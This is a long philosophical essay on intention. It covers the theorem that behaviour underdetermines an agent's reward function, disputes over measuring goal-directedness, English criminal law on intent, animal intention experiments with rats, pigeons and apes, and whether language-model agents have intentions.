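They proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore what the agent wants and simply produce the observed policy. So the man's conduct is logically compatible with his wanting the household dead, wanting them to live for ever, or wanting only something unrelated to them.

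It is natural to reply that some of these explanations are absurdly contrived and that we should prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the planner and the reward function. They then showed that three plainly unreasonable explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

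- The agent wants nothing and simply follows its policy.
- The agent wants, at each moment, to do exactly what it is doing, and does it.
- The agent wants, at each moment, to avoid exactly what it is doing, and always does what it wants least.

These explanations are short because each adds only a line or two to a description of the policy, and every explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. Even if the shortest description of what the man does mentions a goal, such as "he does whatever will kill the most people in the house", a perverse theorist can use that description and add "and he wants none of it".

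A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to include how far the person's conduct departs from what would serve his aims. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An accurate explanation would have to include the strength of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that realistic explanations are longer than the unreasonable ones, but they present this as a conjecture supported by arguments, not as a theorem.

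Even if realistic explanations were the shortest, a further problem would remain. Any good explanation has a counterpart that reverses all the agent's wants and also reverses the planner, so that it serves the new wants as badly as the original served the old ones well. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the man wants the household dead and goes about it sensibly, he pumps, keeps quiet about the poison and sends away anyone who comes to test the water. He would do the same things if he desperately wanted to save them but always chose the means least suited to saving them. The second explanation is longer only by the few symbols needed for the reversals.

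Suppose the onlooker adds this perverse rescuer to her two original suppositions and gives all three equal probability. After the early start, the shower and the late finish, the murderer and the rescuer each have a probability of about 0.45, and the wage-earner about 0.11. However long she watches, the first two will stay level, because each act is as likely under one explanation as under the other. Yet if she wanted to help the man get what he wants, what she should do under one explanation would be the opposite of what she should do under the other.

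An appeal to evolution does not obviously help either, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and animals with opposite aims can do the same things. A creature that wanted to starve and perversely found food would eat as well as one that wanted food and looked for it sensibly, so a creature that always acted against its own aims need not die out.

Yet people routinely judge what others want and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Davidson's principle of charity and Dennett's rule that an agent mostly wants what it ought to want are assumptions of this sort. The result is therefore less of a problem for interpretationists than it may seem. If being interpretable as largely rational is part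 of having aims, the perverse rescuer is not a rival interpretation of the man, because it does not interpret him as a rational agent. For a realist, the man could really be a perverse rescuer, and behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

The theorem is about evidence, so it establishes underdetermination, not the stronger claim of indeterminacy. It also doesn't show that the onlooker should take the rescuer seriously, since she has no reason to believe that anybody's mind contains two matched reversals. But that judgement draws on her beliefs about minds in general, including her own, as well as on what she has seen this man do.

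### Whether goal-directedness is in the system

Some researchers try to measure how goal-directed a system is, and have applied such measures to language models. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues defined a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is optimising for that goal. A mouse in a maze scores high if it moves steadily towards some cheese, and zero if it wanders at random.

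Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A score measures only how well a formal model fits the system, and somebody had to choose the model. The researcher has to decide, for example, whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether the mouse must want it now or would also wait for it. The researcher could always make the description of the goal more specific, and the method has no rule for when to stop.

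The choice of model also affects which goal we attribute to an agent. Suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will end up in it whichever way it turns. Every path is then an optimal way of reaching the black hole, so whether we call the mouse a black-hole seeker depends on how we set up the problem. If two mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other must work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A full model would have to represent what each mouse thinks about the other's thoughts, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. Researchers therefore simplify, for instance by treating the other animal as part of the environment.

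Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a second program could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can implement the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no common trace. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since they tested only a few methods of reading raw weights and admit that the methods might be at fault.

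A defender of these measures can accept that a score depends on a model but deny that this makes it subjective. Once a researcher has specified the goal, the available actions and the alternatives, the mouse's behaviour determines how good the fit is, so two researchers who make the same choices must get the same score. Dennett made a similar reply about the Martians, that they are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. The defender can also test different descriptions of a goal against each other. For example, if the mouse loses interest when someone swaps the cheese for olives, it was not looking for just any food.

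Some of the examples also depend on confusing what a system wants with what it can do. A stone that never reaches the cheese may score the same whatever we suppose it wants, because it cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal to measure a system's abilities separately and then ask how fully it uses them to pursue a goal. They accept that this could resolve such cases. They also do not object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

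Their argument is more persuasive about which goals an agent has than about whether it has any. A measure can rank only the goals that someone has listed, and two of them may fit the behaviour equally well, as with Dennett's rival interpreters of Ella. We would learn little from a high score for "wants the household dead" if nobody had tested "wants his wages".

### What narrows the field

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She can fold, giving up the hand, or call, matching his bet and comparing cards. She holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he had that pair. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win his money and, judging by the cards, thinks she will. Or perhaps she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and his betting has convinced her that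 he will. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, and each explains the call.

One remedy is to change the circumstances. If Alice could see from Bob's cards that she would lose, she would fold if she wanted money and call if she wanted Bob to win. It also helps to see whether an agent passes through the same place from different starting points. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a man who makes a small detour on his way home from work might just be careless. If he also passes through the same street on his way home from the doctor and from a meeting across town, he almost certainly means to go there. Participants in their study likewise grew more confident that an alien intended an intermediate stop when it passed through the same point from several directions.

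Observing how an agent acts when circumstances change can show which of several possible aims it has, but only if we assume that it would pursue any of them fairly sensibly. Otherwise, someone can explain Alice's decision to fold by saying that she wants to lose but is bad at losing.

Knowing the mechanism may help identify an agent's intention when its behaviour fits more than one. Suppose Alice is a computer program. If it estimates its chance of winning from the cards on the table and calls when the chance is above one half, it is playing for money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is *below* one half, it is playing to lose. Both versions call in this hand, but anyone who can read the program can tell them apart. This supports the realist's view that how an agent produces its behaviour bears on what it wants.

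Armstrong and Mindermann add that reading the program settles the matter only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Brains have no such labels, so a neuroscientist who found a signal that rose as the cistern filled would still have to work out whether it stood for progress, danger or the weight of the handle. She would probably begin by comparing it with what the man does.

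The agent can also tell us what he intends. Speech is behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and the perverse rescuer, who reliably defeats his own aims, would presumably misreport them just as reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's own assessments can settle the question, because people give different accounts of their values when the questions are asked in a different order. But once we assume that an agent is roughly rational and usually knows what he is after, what he says can tell us which aim he has, even when other aims would lead to the same conduct for weeks.

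How much the man's denial should change an onlooker's estimate depends on whom he is speaking to. The onlooker in the earlier example thinks it 0.80 likely that he wants to kill. If he denies it to a policeman, as perhaps 95 per cent of murderers and 99 per cent of innocent men would, her estimate should fall only to 0.79. If she instead overhears him denying it to the poisoner, his supposed accomplice, and only one murderer in ten would lie to an accomplice, her estimate should fall to about 0.29.

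### Intent in the criminal courts

Criminal courts have to decide what a defendant intended without a theory of intention, and often when the defendant denies the charge. English law once came close to letting conduct alone decide the question. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), a driver with stolen goods in his car accelerated away while a police constable clung to the side. The constable fell into the path of another vehicle and died. Smith said he had only wanted to shake the man off. The Court of Criminal Appeal replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. The House of Lords restored the murder conviction because a reasonable person would have foreseen serious injury as the natural and probable result, a test under which Smith's own state of mind hardly mattered.

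Parliament changed the rule through section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A court or jury no longer has to infer that a defendant intended a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did. It must decide whether he intended the result "by reference to all the evidence", drawing whatever inferences seem proper in the circumstances. Jurors still nearly always have to reason from what a defendant did to what he intended, but they may now decline to infer that he intended the result.

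If the man at the pump testified that he never meant to poison anyone, his testimony would be part of that evidence. The jurors could reject it after hearing that he had asked how long the dose would take and had warned a friend to drink only wine, but they could not ignore it by assuming that anyone who pumps poisoned water must intend the result. The prosecution has to make them sure of his guilt, so a juror who put the probability at 0.80 would have to acquit.

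In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that jurors may find intent if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what the defendant did and he knew it. A jury could therefore convict the pumper of murder even if it believed that he cared only about his wages and was not aiming at the deaths.

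## Intentions in animals

Unlike the man at the pump, a cat crouching in front of a bird can't say what it intends, yet most people who saw it would say that it intends to catch the bird. If they are right, a creature can have an intention it can never report, and something other than a report makes the ascription true. Anscombe and Dennett both accepted such ascriptions, but Davidson did not.

### The dog under the wrong tree

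Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a squirrel through a wood and ends up barking at the wrong tree. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson (1975) admitted that it is not hard to credit the dog with believing that the squirrel is in that tree. But he also thought that ascribing intentions and beliefs to dogs seems anthropomorphic.

Davidson worried partly about what exactly the dog believes. Suppose the tree is the oldest in the wood and also the one the dog barked at last week. The dog's barking fits either the belief that the squirrel is up the oldest tree or the belief that it is up last week's tree. He also held that nothing could have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

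This is a good reason to be careful about how we word the dog's beliefs, but a weak reason to deny that it has any. A man can intend to saw a plank without intending that it be oak, and a dog's aim might likewise be definite in some respects and unspecified in others. Colin Allen, in *Attributing Intentional States to Animals*, found little support for the claim that we cannot ascribe intentional states to animals because we cannot specify their contents. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, suggests that animals may occupy "islands of practical rationality". An animal could then have a reason for acting in one setting, such as its dealings with its group, but be unable to apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

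Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, therefore asked a more general question, what makes any creature rational. His main argument, applied to intention, has four steps:

1. Intentions depend on beliefs. The dog cannot intend to catch the squirrel without some belief about where it is.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and so understands that what it believes may be false.
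3. To understand this, it must distinguish how things seem to it from how they really are.
4. Only a creature that communicates in language can make that distinction.

For the last step, Davidson returned to his two creatures that respond to an object and to each other. When their responses differ, each can get the idea that one of them is wrong. He compared this with triangulation, in which a surveyor fixes the position of a distant point from both ends of a baseline. Ludwig (2011) points out in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation entered Davidson's work as an analogy. The analogy makes it plausible that creatures can learn about error from one another, but does not prove that this is the only way to learn about it, or that they need a language to do so.

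The second step is weaker still. Davidson supported it with the example of someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. He thought this surprise includes realising that the earlier belief was false. But a creature could correct a belief without thinking about it as a belief. A dog that sees an empty tree and runs to the next one has changed its belief about where the squirrel is, but it may not have thought about that belief at all.

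Young children are another difficulty for Davidson's argument. Most three-year-olds can say where their toys are but fail the standard tests of understanding that someone else can have a false belief. If step 2 requires that understanding, it implies that these children believe nothing. Adina Roskies considers this demanding reading of "the concept of belief" and two others, one of which requires only some conception of an objective world. She argues from developmental and animal research that the argument fails on all three.

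Recent work with chimpanzees suggests that animals can do much of what Davidson reserved for speakers. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees a clue about which container held food, let them choose, and then gave them a clue that pointed to the other container. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice if the second clue was stronger. They also took account of evidence that an earlier clue had been misleading. Davidson could reply that they had only changed what they were disposed to do, but then it is hard to think of anything a creature without speech could do that would count against his view.

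Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as arguing only that we could never confirm that creatures without language think. This claim is easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything a speaker believes. It would mean that a dog might have beliefs that no interpreter could ever confirm.

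### How a cat can intend without saying so

Anscombe summarizes section 47 of *Intention* as saying that the term "intentional" relates to "a form of description of events". We say that a cat is crouching and, more broadly, that it is stalking a bird. If someone asks why it is crouching like that, we answer that it is after the bird and point out where its eye is fixed. The broader description gives the cat's aim in crouching, just as "filling the cistern" gives the pumper's aim in moving his arm. Anscombe adds that the cat must perceive the bird, and that what it does if it catches the bird matters too. The cat doesn't have to describe anything, because the onlooker can both ask "Why?" and answer.

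This form of description also allows for mistakes. In another of her examples, a bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed and gets stuck in the lime that a trapper has smeared there. The bird lands on the twig intentionally, but it does not intentionally land in the lime.

Anscombe held that animals can have intentions but cannot *express* them. Wittgenstein had offered a cat stalking a bird as the natural expression of an intention, and she replied that we might as well call a car's stalling the expression of its being about to stop. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, draws on an earlier paper by Richard Moran and Martin Stone to explain what is distinctive about expressing an intention. If a man says he is happy and later feels sad, his mood has changed, but he has not made a mistake. If he says what he intends to do, however, his words, like the shopper's list, set a standard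 for what he does next. A groan or a crouch sets no such standard. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, says that animals manifest their intentions, while speakers express theirs.

But the bird stuck in the lime has gone wrong by some standard, although it never stated one. Gustafsson later objected to Moran and Stone that if only words could set the standard, we would have made up the bird's intention ourselves. On his own account, we judge the bird by what is good for its kind, and sticking to a twig does not serve its natural ends as pecking at seed does.

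Richter replies that we can often see what an animal is after without knowing its species or what is good for it. A dog that is trying to eat chocolate intends to eat chocolate, even though chocolate can poison dogs. He says that to find out what an animal is trying to do, we should first look, which is surely what people usually do. But two animals may look the same while doing different things, and some of the experiments described below exploit this.

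Calling the actions of both people and cats "intentional" still raises a puzzle. Anscombe thought that a person acts intentionally only under descriptions the person could give, and a cat can give none. In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Marcus answers that the cat knows what it is doing but cannot say so. He contrasts the cat with the right ventricle of the heart, which pumps blood into an artery to get it to the lungs. The ventricle has a function and can fail to perform it, but it knows nothing. A cat stalking a bird slinks when it could have scrambled, and keeps out of the bird's sight, *because* it is stalking the bird. Marcus concludes that the cat must know that it is stalking.

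The conclusion seems too strong. The cat has to know the bird's position and which way it is facing, but it could adjust its path accordingly without also knowing a fact about itself. Marcus has better grounds for saying that the cat's behavior is more flexible than the ventricle's and that perception guides it.

He and Gustafsson agree that people can form intentions and put off doing anything about them, whereas a cat's aim exists only in what it does. A cat held back from a mouse may still intend to catch it, but it will strain and watch. Marcus leaves open which animals are like people in this respect, and apes may be. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let bonobos and orangutans take a tool they could not yet use out of a test room. Some kept it overnight and brought it back the next day, when they used it to get food. During the night, nothing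 they did could be described as getting the food, except perhaps keeping the tool.

### What a monkey means by "leopard"

Dennett had fewer doubts about animals. In 1971, he imagined visiting a planet whose inhabitants look nothing like us. If natural selection had shaped them, we could work out what endangers them and what they need, and start ascribing beliefs and desires to them at once. He admitted this was anthropomorphising, but called it "conceptually innocent" because it assumes that they are rational and perceive things, not that they share our tastes or fears. He also thought psychologists of every school would struggle to design animal experiments without such expectations.

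Dennett's *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983) applied the stance to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler had played recordings of these calls when no predator was near and found that the monkeys still responded appropriately. For instance, they ran into the trees when they heard the leopard call. Dennett asked what a monkey, Tom, is doing when he gives the leopard call within hearing of another monkey, Sam. He ordered the possible answers by how many beliefs and desires they nest inside one another.

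| Order | What Tom is doing |
|---|---|
| Zero | He feels a kind of alarm that makes him cry out, and wants nothing from Sam. |
| First | He wants Sam to run into the trees. |
| Second | He wants Sam to believe that there is a leopard. |
| Third | He wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees. |
| Fourth | He wants Sam to recognise that Tom wants him to believe that there is a leopard. |

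The answers lead to different predictions. If the call were only a symptom of alarm, Tom should give it when he is alone. Dennett had heard from Seyfarth that lone males travelling between groups climb a tree in silence when they see a leopard, which counts against the simplest version of the zero-order answer. A defender of that answer can say that alarm produces a cry only when other monkeys are near, but would have to add this condition after the fact.

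Seyfarth also told Dennett about a fight between two groups of monkeys. A monkey on the losing side gave the leopard call when there was no leopard, all the monkeys ran for the trees, and the losing group regained its ground. A single story like this proves little, since the monkey may have made a mistake. Dennett advised researchers to set up situations in which a clever monkey would do something that a simpler one would not, instead of waiting for a lucky anecdote.

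In experiments, monkeys have behaved more like first-order intentional systems than second-order ones. Cheney and Seyfarth (1990) showed macaque mothers food or a threatening person, and varied whether their offspring had seen it too. The mothers did not call more when their offspring had seen nothing, as they should have if they wanted to change what their offspring believed. Wild chimpanzees came closer to the second order. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) put model snakes on forest paths in Uganda and found that a chimpanzee was more likely to give an alarm call if others in its group had not yet seen the snake.

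Kristin Andrews objects that Dennett is not entitled to treat these orders as open possibilities. Psychologists distinguish creatures that only have beliefs from those that also ascribe beliefs to others, and say that the second group has a theory of mind. According to Dennett, the best way to predict an intentional system is to ascribe beliefs and desires to it. Vervets are intentional systems and deal successfully with other vervets, so it seems to follow that they ascribe beliefs to one another, and that a chess computer ascribes beliefs to its opponent. If this were right, almost any creature with beliefs would have a theory of mind, and the distinction would be nearly empty.

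Andrews recommends giving up the idea that ascribing beliefs is always the best way to predict intentional behaviour. People also predict one another from past conduct, without considering what anybody thinks, which she calls the inductive stance. A monkey could likewise learn from past conduct that others run when it makes a certain noise. Dennett can accept this without giving up much of his account. In his own example, an asylum attendant copes with a patient without the intentional stance, so he did not think that people always need it to predict one another. On his account, what a vervet believes about other vervets depends on which ascription best predicts its own behaviour, and the macaque mothers are easier to predict if we ascribe no beliefs about beliefs to them. But Andrews's objection does refute the simple inference that if a creature has beliefs, its companions must know that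 it has them.

### The lever and the spoiled pellets

Some psychologists wanted a stricter standard. In *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language Within Comparative Psychology*, Heyes (1987) examined Dennett's and the ethologist Donald Griffin's arguments for describing animals in intentional terms, and complained that Dennett suggested too few experiments.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. Any experiment has to overcome this difficulty. A Florida State University teaching note on Davidson's argument gives the example of male wasps that try to mate with the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Whether a wasp has made a mistake depends on whether it was trying to copulate or to produce offspring,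 and the note claims that for the wasp there is no difference between these aims. A man who uses contraception shows that they differ for him. The question is whether an animal could show something similar.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an act is intentional only if it depends on both a belief that the act will produce a particular outcome and a desire for that outcome. An animal acting intentionally should therefore pass two tests. It should stop if the act no longer produces the outcome, and also if the outcome loses its value.

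Rats can pass the first test. Lynn Hammond (1980) trained rats to press a lever for water, then began delivering water just as often when they did not press. The rats still received plenty of water, but they pressed much less.

For the second test, Christopher Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived whether they pressed or not. Away from the lever, they then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, so that it came to dislike that kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no food. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the free ones.

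The rats got no food in the last stage, so they could not find out by pressing the lever that it led to something they now disliked. To press less from the start, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that the pellets were bad. A rat that pressed only because pressing had brought food in the past would have carried on as before.

Some rats do exactly this. Adams (1982) found that rats which had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets were spoiled, but rats which had earned 500 kept pressing. With practice, the action had apparently become a habit. Nobody could have told the two groups apart during training, so Richter's advice to look and see has to include observing what an animal does when its circumstances change.

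Brain damage can also affect which kind of pressing a rat shows. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) found that rats with damage to one part of the frontal cortex kept pressing for spoiled food even after little training, while heavily trained rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjusted their pressing to the food's value. A realist would expect this if different inner states produce the action and the habit. Dennett can accept the result too, because the two groups of rats behave differently when the food's value changes, and so show different patterns.

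Even a rat that passes both tests may not have what Bratman would call an intention. It acts on a belief and a desire, but it has not necessarily decided in advance what to do or ruled out other plans. The tests are meant to detect an aim in acting, the last of Anscombe's three headings, not a commitment to act later.

### Food that runs away

Wayne Hershberger (1986) arranged a bowl of food so that it moved away twice as fast as a young chick ran towards it, and came nearer twice as fast as the chick walked away. A rational animal should easily learn to walk away to get the food, but the chicks kept chasing the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson take this to suggest that a chick's approach to food does not depend on a belief that approaching will get it the food, even though it appears to in a farmyard.

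Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disagreed. They argued that no single experiment can refute an ascription of belief, because we can always change some other assumption about the animal. They also argued that the tests ignore how animals evolved and live, and pointed out that the chicks reached the bowl about 30 per cent of the time. This might be often enough for a chick to keep believing that approaching works.

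In reply, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) agreed in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that no experiment is decisive by itself. They described how easily a researcher could misinterpret one. Rats that learned to press for sugar solution while hungry change their behaviour when they are thirsty instead only if they have already consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty, and so had a chance to learn what these are worth to a thirsty rat. A researcher who did not know this could expect the change without that experience and, when it did not occur, wrongly conclude that the pressing was not intentional.

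But they thought the greater danger was never giving up an ascription of intention. People are tempted to see aims even in sunflowers that turn to the light. Anyone who thinks animals really have intentions should be able to say what would show that a given movement is not intentional.

They answered the point about the chicks with the case of a pigeon. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal when it appeared. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After many trials without food, the bird stopped pecking and the food returned, but then it started pecking again and the food stopped. It completed two such cycles in 40 trials. Allen and Bekoff's explanation doesn't fit this case, because getting food by *not* pecking led the bird to start pecking again.

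This is good evidence that the pigeon's pecking was not caused by a belief that pecking would produce food. It is much weaker evidence that pigeons have no such beliefs about anything, or that this bird did not want the food. Heyes and Dickinson illustrated the cycle with an anecdote about the love life of someone called Tony. If a person can pursue someone in this self-defeating way, failing the test shows something about one kind of act, not about everything the agent does.

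Allen and Bekoff also objected that a mental state might be about something in the world without causing behaviour that is rational in light of it. A predator's search image of its prey or a bee's map of its surroundings might be examples. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anybody could then tell such a state from one that is not about anything. The fact that the bee's behaviour suits its surroundings does not settle the question, because evolution can produce such behaviour without giving the animal any reasons. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that researchers have to put animals in situations where what normally works no longer does. Their argument is convincing as a rule for collecting evidence, but as an account of what intentions are, it would exclude any intention that an animal never has the chance to show in an experiment.

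### Reading intentions and having them

Chimpanzees apparently notice what others intend. In *"Unwilling" versus "unable"* (2004), Josep Call and colleagues had an experimenter start to pass food to chimpanzees through a hole and then fail to hand it over. Sometimes he was unwilling and teased them with the food, and sometimes he clumsily dropped it or could not get it through. The chimpanzees got no food either way, but when he was unwilling they begged and banged more, and left sooner. They may have understood what he was trying to do, or they may have learned from living with people that certain movements usually come before food.

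This experiment tests whether chimpanzees *ascribe* intentions, but a creature could have intentions without being able to recognise them in others. For evidence of apes' own intentions, researchers study their gestures. They usually count a gesture as intentional if the ape directs it at someone who can see it, waits for a response, and then persists or tries something else until it gets what it seems to want.

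Erica Cartmill and Richard Byrne (2007) studied captive orangutans that could see a tasty food and a dull one. When a keeper gave them only half of the tasty food, as if she had partly understood, they mostly repeated their earlier gestures. When she gave them the dull food, they switched to different gestures. So they distinguished being half understood from being misunderstood, which is hard to explain without saying that they wanted something in particular from her.

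Recent studies extend the evidence to other species and test whether animals respond to what a partner knows. Vesta Eleuteri and colleagues (2025) offered apples to semi-captive elephants in Zimbabwe, and the elephants rarely gestured unless the experimenter was looking at them. They kept gesturing when they received only some of the apples. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (2025), Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye hid food under one of several cups while a bonobo watched. The bonobo's human partner could see this in only some trials. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where the food was hidden. In Dennett's terms, this looks like a second-order intention to change what someone knows. But the study tested only three bonobos, all with long experience of people, and they might have learned that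 pointing helps when something has blocked the partner's view.

### What could take the place of a report

None of these animals tells us that it has an intention, as the pumper can. Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) describes an experiment that comes closest to letting an animal comment on its own mind. Two monkeys each saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four. They earned a peanut only if they chose correctly. On most trials, the monkey could decline the test before the four pictures appeared and settle for an ordinary food pellet.

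If the monkeys could tell whether they remembered the picture, they should have declined the test when they had forgotten it. They were more accurate on the tests they had chosen than on those Hampton made them take, and they tended to decline when he had shown them no picture. Because they had to decide before seeing the four pictures, they could not have been reacting to how hard the choice looked. The simplest explanation is that something in the monkey responded to whether a memory was present, much as the monitor in inner-sense theories is supposed to respond to an intention.

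However, these monkeys were judging whether they remembered a picture. Hampton could check each judgement against the picture he had shown them, but an experimenter has no such record of what an animal intends. Also, a monkey that can tell whether it remembers a picture may not be able to tell what it is about to do, or why.

Other experiments test something closer to knowledge of action. Richard Beninger and colleagues (1974) trained rats to press one of four levers when a buzzer sounded, to indicate whether they had just been washing their faces, rearing up, walking or keeping still. Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga (2011) had chimpanzees move a cursor with a trackball while a second cursor replayed movements from an earlier trial, and the chimpanzees could pick out the one they were controlling. But on Anscombe's view, an agent knows what it is doing without observing it, whereas the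 rats may have relied on the feeling in their limbs, and the chimpanzees probably compared what they saw with how they were moving the ball.

To get closer to a statement of intention, an experimenter would have to train an animal to signal what it was *going* to do, and then see whether it did so. The obvious training method, rewarding the animal whenever its act matched its signal, would spoil the result, because the animal could learn to press the left lever and then go left simply as a two-part routine for getting food. McGeer's speaker also makes his statement come true by acting on it, but unlike the animal, he has told a friend something she can rely on and hold him to.

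## Whether artificial agents have intentions

An experimenter can change a rat's circumstances to find out whether it presses a lever on purpose, and could do much the same with a machine. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended speaking of a machine's purposes, which many people think is a mistake. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He considered an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascription is easiest to justify for a thermostat, whose workings we know, and most useful for things whose workings we hardly understand. His *Comments on Dennett's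 True Believers* (1979) objects that Dennett demanded too complete a set of mental states before ascribing any. McCarthy suspected that we can sometimes ascribe beliefs to a thing without ascribing goals, and he compared calling a thermostat intentional with counting 1 as a number. On this view, a machine could have part of what intending involves without having the rest.

### Language models and agents

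A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's developers first train it to predict a vast amount of existing text. They then adjust it, usually by having people or other models rate its answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant.

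Engineers now use "agent" to mean a language model that a program runs repeatedly and connects to tools such as a web browser. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes agents that write software. These agents break a large task into smaller ones, write code in several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it.

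### The interpretationist case

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some artificial agents already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, and began with a written backstory that included its goals. The program recorded what each resident observed and used the model to select important memories and write a plan for each day. One resident, whose backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in the town, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in its plans.

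Without the goal of a party, these conversations would be a list of unrelated events. Someone who knows the goal can predict that the next neighbour will get an invitation too. Ascribing this goal also seems to meet Bennett's unity condition, because it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers.

Whether this is enough depends on which of two kinds of interpretationism we accept, a distinction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow from the philosopher William Child. According to pure interpretationism, anything that we can suitably interpret as having certain beliefs has them. According to supplemented interpretationism, it must also meet some further condition. The pure version may imply that thermometers have beliefs. On Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reading, Dennett avoids this by requiring that ascribing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical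 object or an artefact would. Language models seem to satisfy this condition. In practice, nobody can predict what a chatbot will write by following the arithmetic inside it, but we can often do so by asking what a helpful assistant would want to say.

A stricter interpretationist might also require that the behaviour not come from anything like Block's look-up table. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two experiments relevant to this requirement. In one, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the model played just as well in those games as in the others. In the other, Nanda and colleagues trained a model to do clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again after reaching a maximum.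 It first memorised the answers and failed on new sums, but later learned a general method and discarded what it had memorised. These experiments show that such networks can do more than memorise, but because each model was trained for a single task, they don't show how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from memory.

Davidson's conditions are harder to apply. He thought that only creatures with language have thoughts, which seems to favour a chatbot over a dog. But he also thought that words first acquire meaning when two creatures respond to the same object and to each other, and a model that learned only from text has never responded to a cat, for example. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused people to write about cats, so the model is still connected to cats through a longer causal chain. Many models now also take in pictures, and some control robot arms. A model that discusses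 a photograph with the person who took it comes fairly close to the situation Davidson described.

Anscombe's question "Why?" also applies to a coding agent. The agent may have changed a line to correct a function, and corrected the function to make the program pass its tests. An onlooker can supply these answers, as with the cat stalking a bird. Unlike the cat, the agent can also write down a plan and act on it later. But it may lack the knowledge of its own actions that Anscombe thought essential to intentional action in people.

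### The case against

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. One reason for doubt is that a system that only produces text can hardly act. They answer that a person who could only type might still have plans.

As evidence of such plans, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study of early ChatGPT models playing the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the player who accepts or refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein find this suggestive, but it is weak evidence of an aim, because the earlier game might have influenced the later offer without the model aiming at any particular result.

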